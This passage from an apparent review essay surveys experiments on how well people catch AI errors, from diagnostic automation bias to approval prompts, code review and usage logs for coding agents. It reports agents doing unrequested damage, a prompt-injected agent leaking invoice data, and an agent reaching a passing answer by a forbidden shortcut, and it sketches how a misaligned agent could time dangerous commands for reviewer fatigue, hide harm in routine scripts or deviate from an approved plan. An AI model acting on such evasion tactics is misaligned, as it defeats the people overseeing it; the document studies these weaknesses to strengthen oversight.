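In most of these studies, the machine's reliability stayed the same, but in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), it fell to zero during the experiment. The researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants read that the AI system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

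The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians overrode 58% of them. Always following the AI would have given an accuracy of zero in that block, and guessing at random would have given about 50%. In each of the last three blocks, physicians did worse with the AI's help than physicians in the same trial did when they judged the recordings unaided.

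After the experiment, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes. On a five-point scale, average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong. The physicians' confidence in their own classifications fell by about as much, and sooner. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they disagreed with a supposedly excellent system.

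The result matters for the strongest theoretical case for a human check, in which a company withdraws the system the first time a reviewer catches it doing harm. These physicians rejected several recommendations each, on average, yet most did not conclude that the machine was failing. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also monitor performance across many patients, where such a decline would be easier to see. A company could similarly log rejected commands and have someone other than the programmer look for a pattern.

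These figures can serve as rough detection rates. The last column below shows how much the check would have to increase use of the AI to cancel the check's benefit.

| Experiment | Reviewers | The machine's error | Share of errors people avoided | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students | Silence about an event | 59% | 2.5 times |
| Skitka | Students | Wrong instruction | 35% | 1.5 times |
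| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong grade | 20% | 1.2 times |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Wrong grade | 46% | 1.8 times |
| Study covered by AuntMinnie | Radiologists | Missed cancer | 39% | 1.6 times |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and final-year students | Wrong classification, last block | 58% | 2.4 times |

All of the rates are well below the 90% or 99% that would make a human check a strong defence by itself. The tasks differ too much for an average to be useful, and several experimenters chose difficult cases. Still, a company that expects its reviewers to catch 90% of errors would need evidence that its own task is much easier than these.

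### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

People also give too much weight to suggestions from other people, so some of this may be ordinary anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, separated anchoring from the effect of knowing that a suggestion came from AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. The correct mark was always either 8 or 2, and a list beside the work showed which of the five answers were correct.

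When the mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.4 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI system had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference. Their analysis suggests that teachers let the harsh mark stand partly because they saw the AI as competent, though the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had marked the work.

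The label had a small effect compared with the mark itself. Leaving the harsh 5 unchanged would have produced a three-point error, and teachers removed only about half of it, even when they thought a colleague had given the mark and they could simply count the correct answers. Much of what looks like deference to machines is therefore probably deference to any existing proposal. This is a problem for approval prompts, which always show a proposal, and it suggests that persuading reviewers to distrust AI would fix only part of it.

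### Overriding good advice

The grading experiment could not show whether teachers override correct marks, because every mark in it was wrong. In the heart-sound trial, physicians did reject some correct recommendations. They would have scored 90% in the first block by always agreeing with the AI, but they scored 81%. Accepting the AI's one wrong recommendation explains at most ten of the 19 points they lost, so the rest must have come from rejecting correct ones.

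Something similar happens with harder problems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and the model alone 92%. The physicians evidently made little use of advice that was better than their own judgement. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes this kind of failure to overconfidence and attachment to first impressions, and reports that critics concluded a human reviewer may add only noise when the AI is consistently better.

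For loss of control, rejecting a safe action is a much smaller mistake than approving a harmful one. But a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every harmful act. False alarms also take time, and a company that sees its reviewers overrule good decisions has a reasonable argument for removing them. That argument looks stronger as the system improves, although it relies on average accuracy, which is a very poor measure of the risk of rare disasters.

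### Where people and AI do better together

The most impressive evidence for using AI to assist people comes from a Swedish trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost 106,000 women were randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sorted the mammograms by risk, sent some to one radiologist and others to two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Healthy women received the all-clear 98.5% of the time in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but chance could explain the difference. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to Sánchez.

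This trial was far larger and more realistic than any of the experiments with planted errors, and it should count heavily against the idea that AI advice generally makes experts worse. Wrong advice does harm when it occurs, but a good system gives it rarely enough that patients benefit overall. But the trial did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Its result could come mostly from the AI catching the radiologists' mistakes and from the sorting, which reserved a second reading for the cases most likely to need one.

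A false alarm rate of 1.5% is excellent in cancer screening, where it means about 15 false alarms for every six cancers found. But if one in a million of an AI agent's commands were harmful, a human reviewer with the same rate would raise about 15,000 false alarms for each harmful command. People would very likely stop taking the alarms seriously before a real one came.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, with 370 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary that discusses the analysis, gives the gain over people alone as 0.64 standard deviations and the shortfall against the better of the two as 0.23. People with AI outperformed people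 alone in 85% of the studies.

The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more gains. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people alone outperformed the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice about it. The heart-sound trial is an exception, since the physicians were better than the failing AI but still did worse when they used it, perhaps because they believed it was 96% accurate.

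Both conditions are unfavourable for human approval as a safeguard against loss of control, because approving an action is a decision and an advanced system would presumably be better than its reviewer at much of the work. But Vaccaro and colleagues compared overall performance. A person could lower a system's average performance while still preventing its worst actions, and the averages don't show whether people do this in practice.

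### Judging before seeing the answer

If people anchor on the machine's answer, one remedy is to hide it until they have given their own. Green mentions this as one way human checks might improve. The luggage experiments gave it some support, since when the advice came after people had looked, it protected them against time pressure.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested what they call cognitive forcing functions, designs that push people to think before they accept an answer. Participants swapped ingredients in meals to make them healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted a smaller share of the wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation, but they still accepted many.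 Participants also liked the most effective designs least, which may make companies less likely to keep them in commercial products.

The heart-sound trial tested the remedy on physicians. Half of them classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to resist wrong recommendations better. In the last block it scored 52%, against 65% for the physicians who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm and no evidence that it helps. The unaided judgements of the physicians who judged first did not get worse from block to block, but these physicians gave up some correct answers after the AI recommended a different one.

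An independent judgement therefore helps little if the person who made it can drop it at once. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish mammography study, ScreenTrustCAD, that prevented this. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI counted as an independent third reader. If its risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither of the two had flagged it. This method did better than conventional reading. The two radiologists could not defer to the AI because they did not know its result, and nobody could settle a disagreement by quietly changing their mind.

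Such a design would be hard to apply to agents. A radiologist can read a mammogram quickly without help, but a programmer who had to work out the right command before seeing the assistant's would be doing most of the assistant's job. The design might still be worthwhile for a few especially dangerous actions. One person could write down in advance what the agent should and should not do, and someone else would handle any mismatch.

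### From single recommendations to loss of control

In nearly all of these experiments, reviewers had the information they needed to get the right answer. The students' gauges were never wrong, and the teachers had a list of correct answers. Someone who approves an agent's command often cannot see what it will affect. The machine's errors were also common, from about one event in eight in the flight simulator to every recording in the last block of the heart-sound trial. Reviewers with less information and much rarer errors to find would probably catch a smaller share of them. However, no patient suffered when a physician misjudged a recording, and reviewers with real responsibility for high-stakes decisions might look harder and catch more.

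The experimenters planted errors but didn't try to deceive each reviewer individually. A misaligned system could, for example by giving a plausible reason for a harmful act. Two of the studies come a little closer to this, because Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions and the failing heart-sound system was right nine times in ten at first. A misaligned system could deliberately build trust in the same way, for much longer and much more convincingly. The rates in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for sabotage.

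The scoring also limits what these experiments can show about gradual loss of control. They count agreement with a correct AI recommendation as a success, which makes sense for diagnosing patients. But people who accept thousands of correct recommendations in a row may stop forming their own opinions, and none of the scores in these studies would measure that change. A separate colonoscopy study does address this by testing doctors without AI after they had used it.

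Finally, each recommendation in these experiments was right or wrong by itself, and each case ended with the person's answer. An AI agent issues a series of commands that can each look harmless, and a reviewer may have to stop one because of what it would make possible many steps later.

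## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user agrees, and the auditor receives the data the user wanted to hold back.

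*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why approving one action at a time can fail. Nothing is wrong with the last step by itself. To see the problem, the user would have to connect that step with something the agent did several steps earlier and with a restriction from the start of the task.

An approval prompt may not show what the proposed step will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains.

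People supervising agents can also miss errors in work that looks finished. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company supervise an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed the estimate.

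In a second study, 12 employees checked finished answers using different summaries of the agent's work. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out every step correctly.

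In a third study, the researchers built a better interface around the list of requirements. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77%, against 73% with the standard display). They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. Groups of twelve are too small to give precise rates, but they are enough to show that a display can make people more confident without making them much better at checking.

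*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise agents while they run. Approval prompts are the most common way to do this.

### One dangerous command among many

The largest experiment on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

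Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed. It follows that both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring human approval on top of the automated check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people were also unusually likely to miss the commands that the check missed.

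Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend over a longer period, with 400 repeat reviewers of agents' code approving more of it as they gained experience. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been reading the least from the start.

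If reviewers catch 13.6% of harmful commands, a 16% increase in use would cancel the benefit of the check. The low rate also undermines the plan of withdrawing a system the first time a reviewer catches it doing harm, because on average about six harmful commands would get through before the first catch. At a detection rate of 5%, 19 would get through.

These numbers may not apply directly to working programmers, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the wrong folder. Someone with a week's work in that folder would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the commands were clearly dangerous. In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, which doesn't suggest much scrutiny either, although most of those prompts are presumably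 harmless.

Testing each person only once also leaves it unclear whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could look for the careful people and have them supervise the agents.

Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours, and it published the study when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many users. Its check was likely built to block the kinds of commands that the company considers clearly dangerous. The announcement gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment, so it is unclear how many safe commands the check would have blocked. Some outside evidence suggests that the check works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past it. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened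 it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is defensible, because a programmer examining one important change is in a very different position from one answering the fifty-first prompt of the session. But the experiment doesn't show how much the programmer examining a single change would catch.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied faults that people could find only by looking for them. They asked 36 programmers to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the tests it had to pass before programmers could submit their work, and a comment explained the fault. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but violated a less obvious requirement. The researchers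 had told all participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did some checking of their own, but much of it was too general to help, such as rerunning the example that came with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Tests with only ordinary charges would miss this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

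Programmers produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases. In five of these they did not realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test. A reviewer who only had to reject faulty code would need to recognise the defect but not fix it, and by that standard the detection rate would be about 45% rather than 39%.

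Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates varied even more between defects, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that slowing people down would make them catch more defects. But when they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think.

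A visible failure seemed to make programmers more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the second group contained only six people. Programmers had resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the failure's effect had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about that level rather than dropping to 9%, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

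Learning about their own mistakes may have helped the programmers more. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had really performed, and the share of silent defects the programmers resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They chose better checks and interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and when they missed a defect, they were still nearly as confident as before. Still, the result is a reason for companies that plant harmless errors to tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed.

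These were short functions, and longer or more complicated code is probably harder to check. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI system had written the code made no reliable difference. Yet 61% of 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes, so reviewers may be less strict with AI than they believe.

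### When reviewers catch more

Some experiments have found much higher detection rates. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of which violated the user's instructions. They divided the volunteers into four groups, each of which saw a different amount of information:

- With only a short description of the action, people stopped 45% of the harmful requests.
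- With the exact details of the command, they stopped 57%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions as well, they stopped 68%.
- With the same facts arranged to show the combined effect of the relevant steps, they stopped 76%.

In the invoice example, the last display would show the user that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so most of the gain came from giving people more facts. Decisions also took longer. The typical one took 33 seconds with the last display and 16 with the first, so a full-time reviewer would get through only about half as many requests. People also rejected 14% of the legitimate requests, up from 8%.

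In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people with no professional background in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

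Results for individual actions varied widely around the average. About 79% of these people refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% stopped it from phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Each prompt described the action in plain language, so most people who allowed the call probably didn't mind it. The experiment therefore partly measured which actions people will tolerate, and they would presumably be less tolerant of a dangerous one.

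A second group saw fewer prompts because an AI system filtered them. The system approved eight of the necessary actions itself and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People still blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, no better than the first group, which was asked about every action. With just 18 actions in the day, the first group may not have had enough prompts to get tired of them.

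A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" each for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81% of the time and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came up for approval, so this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

People can also stop harm without understanding it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), people supervised an agent on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with pre-ticked consent boxes. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent. They often stopped it because it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they had never identified. However, they tended to look only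 at what the agent was doing and noticed fewer manipulative designs than when they browsed alone.

The table compares the detection rates. As before, the last column shows how much the check would have to increase use to cancel its benefit.

| Experiment | What people checked | How often it was harmful or wrong | Share caught | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands | One prompt per session | 14% | 1.2 times |
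| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code that passed its tests | One task in three, plus one in three with a visible failure | 39% | 1.7 times |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Finished answers | Two in three | 39–65% | 1.6–2.9 times |
| Yan, approval of every action | Everyday actions | 7 in 18 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Requests | One in two | 45% | 1.8 times |
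| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect | Requests | One in two | 76% | 4.1 times |

The only experiment in which harm was rare had the lowest rate. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity was the reason, though the picture searches by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also suggest that it was. Harmful acts by a real agent would probably be much rarer than one per session, so the higher rates are best read as showing how well people can do when they have good information and expect trouble.

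Of the two main experiments, Anthropic's gives better evidence of how often people notice an obvious danger they aren't expecting, because it is large and places the harm among routine prompts. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues is small, but it followed each programmer through several tasks and recorded what they did, so it can show why checks fail.

### Systems that try to deceive the reviewer

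Neither experiment tested a system that was trying to deceive its reviewer. The testers saw an openly dangerous command, and the programmers faced defects that nobody had tailored to their habits. The closest evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which only 8.6% of people working with compromised agents that misled them noticed anything wrong after a general warning, and 25% did when alerts interrupted their work. An outsider had corrupted those agents, but a misaligned agent could mislead its user in much the same way.

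Such an agent would also have some control over when and how it asks for approval. It could count its approval prompts and hold a dangerous command until after the fiftieth, when the relevant detection rate in Anthropic's experiment would be about 5% rather than 13.6%. It could put the harmful part inside a script with a routine name, or spread it over several steps, as in the invoice example. People who stop an agent only when it surprises them would have no reason to step in if it behaved as they expected.

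One defence is to give reviewers information that the agent cannot alter. Hossain and colleagues designed a display that relies on a separate monitor's record of what the agent does instead of the agent's own account. In their tests, the monitor detected 89% of 120 violations. However, the volunteers saw displays that the researchers knew to be correct. In real use, the display won't show a violation that the monitor misses, and the reviewer may then assume that the action is safe.

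## Records of how people supervise AI in everyday use

Records of everyday use can show how much of an AI system's work people look at, but not what share of harmful acts they catch. Calculating that share requires knowing which acts were harmful. Experimenters know because they planted the harmful acts, but in everyday use nobody knows for certain. Many users of coding agents also switch off human checks, an option that participants in experiments usually don't have.

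### Approvals, plans and standing permissions

People approve 97% of the permission prompts that Claude Code shows them, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If one prompt in a million were harmful, a perfect reviewer who rejected nothing else would approve 99.9999% of prompts and someone who never read any would approve 100%, a difference too small to detect in any usage record.

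In the simple model, the share of prompts that people reject is p·d + (1−p)·f, where f is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts that they reject. If p is tiny, p·d is close to zero whatever the detection rate d is. The 3% of prompts that users reject are therefore mostly harmless commands, which they perhaps turn down because they would prefer a different approach. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence than this 3% figure that people overlook danger.

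Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. A plan covers what to build and how, which users have opinions about, whereas a permission prompt may be the fortieth of the day and concern a technical detail. The contrast suggests that people use their judgement more when the question is rare and they understand it.

This doesn't show that people who ask for plans are better at spotting danger in them. Someone who rejects a plan may want a different design, and people who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. Reviewing plans looks like a good way for people to keep deciding what gets built, which matters for preventing a gradual loss of control. It would do little against an agent that wrote an acceptable plan and then did something else.

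In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely. Allowing Python is hardly narrower than allowing every command, because a Python program can also delete files. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with rules, so between about a quarter and a half of active users had in effect approved everything in advance.

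At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. If those sessions contain a quarter of the agent's actions, even a perfect reviewer of everything else would have an overall detection rate of at most 75%. A reviewer who matched the testers' 13.6% detection rate would have an overall rate of about 10%. Some of these users may be skipping the prompts at little risk because they run the agent in an isolated environment.

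Standing permissions also make the 97% figure look slightly worse, because if users have already exempted their most routine commands, the remaining prompts should deserve more attention than average.

Some users skip approval prompts for some tasks but not others. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers who mostly use auto mode. Kai Zhou, who works at the self-driving company Nuro, dislikes clicking "approve" and often runs three or four sessions at once, but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure.

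Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are not a random sample. Users who save their attention for high-stakes work must also recognise in advance which work is dangerous. This is easier when the risk is an accident than when it is an agent looking for a moment when nobody is checking.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm the agent did under each kind of check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database.

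Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. If it flagged one manual session in 100 and one auto-mode session in 30, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.08% of all auto-mode sessions. Manual approval would look safer whenever auto-mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely as manual ones to be flagged, which is conceivable if, for example, a blocked command tends to trigger a flag.

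Users also chose which mode to work in. If many of them switch to manual approval for live systems, as Kunsman does, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers. However, according to Vorwerck, the agent works about nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode. If auto-mode sessions therefore contain more actions, their lower rate of harm understates auto mode's advantage.

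The comparison is weak evidence about which check is better. It is stronger evidence for the more modest claim that an agent can do serious damage nobody asked for while a person is in the loop. Some of that damage may have happened under a standing permission, with no prompt for approval, in which case the fault would lie in how the oversight was set up and not in anyone's inattention.

### From approving to watching

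Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives a more favourable picture of users who stop approving each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from being in the loop to on the loop.

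The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often than less experienced ones, and leave about 91% of turns alone. Much of the extra intervention may not be about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't list stopping something dangerous among the common reasons, although some of the corrections may have done that.

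Someone watching an agent also has to react quickly, because half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and a deletion takes effect at once. During long turns, people stop watching. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, and agents have since become capable of much longer work. Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m.

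Experience may explain only part of the difference between new and experienced users. The study followed people who had joined since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring about ordinary use, though it still amounts to about 8,000 actions. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions without access to any review outside the conversation.

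The study also counts the agent's own questions as a form of oversight. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but a misaligned agent could choose not to ask.

### What developers do when they supervise

Usage records count clicks but can't show what people were thinking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers supervised agents in four ways. They set limits before the work began, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces. They sometimes watched the agent run, and they reviewed the result.

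The developers rarely watched their agents closely, and most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative. This fits poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users actively monitor their agents, but the two findings may be compatible. Some of the developers noticed trouble from crude signs such as an unusually long run, and slowness was also a common reason for interrupting Claude Code. One developer found that an agent did not recover once it had gone wrong, so the only remedy was to stop it and start again.

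Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers skipped monitoring partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. That habit was reasonable in 2025 but is less so when an agent works overnight, because more can go wrong before anyone looks.

When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
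- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The shortcut about tests would miss the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Relying on the plan has a similar weakness. A user may check the plan carefully, as the 39% rejection rate suggests, and still not notice that the agent departed from it.

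Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is more worrying, because it removes the check where the person is least able to recover from a mistake. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

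Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and it is hard to see how anyone could supervise a productive agent without some of them. The developers also used them selectively. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The study included only 17 people, so it can't show how common each habit is. Most were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, and other users probably find supervision harder.

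### A right answer by the wrong method

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether agents could do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them.

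That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin of error and would have passed. The researchers found the problem only by checking the agent's steps. A scientist who wanted only the number would have had no reason to check them, and might have used the agent on another group of flies for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

Another mistake was harder to see because the program would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible. The laboratory used two programming languages, one that numbers the first item in a list 0 and one that numbers it 1. An agent that moved data between them without adjusting for this would attach every label to the wrong frame of video.

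The lead researcher had a quick test for larger mistakes. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if a graph of the two legs didn't show this, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. Expertise like this can make checking faster. But the legs would still alternate if every label were off by one frame, so the graph could look right when the labels were wrong.

The team also argued about how much of the method to put in the instructions. Brief instructions left more of the scientific decisions to the agent and gave the researchers more to check, while detailed ones required the researchers to do much of the thinking beforehand. Anyone who delegates to an agent faces some version of this choice, because the work that makes an agent valuable also needs checking.

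Passi and Singh say oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention, conditions much like those of Sterz and colleagues. They think companies concentrate on intervention, through pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to judge when to intervene. Providing more information isn't enough by itself. In one case they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The record was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

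The laboratory's researchers were evaluating agents, so they examined the agents' methods far more closely than most users would. This makes the fly example more relevant to loss of control, because an agent could reach its goal by forbidden means and still deliver a good result, and a person who checked only the result would approve it.

### When the AI only gives advice

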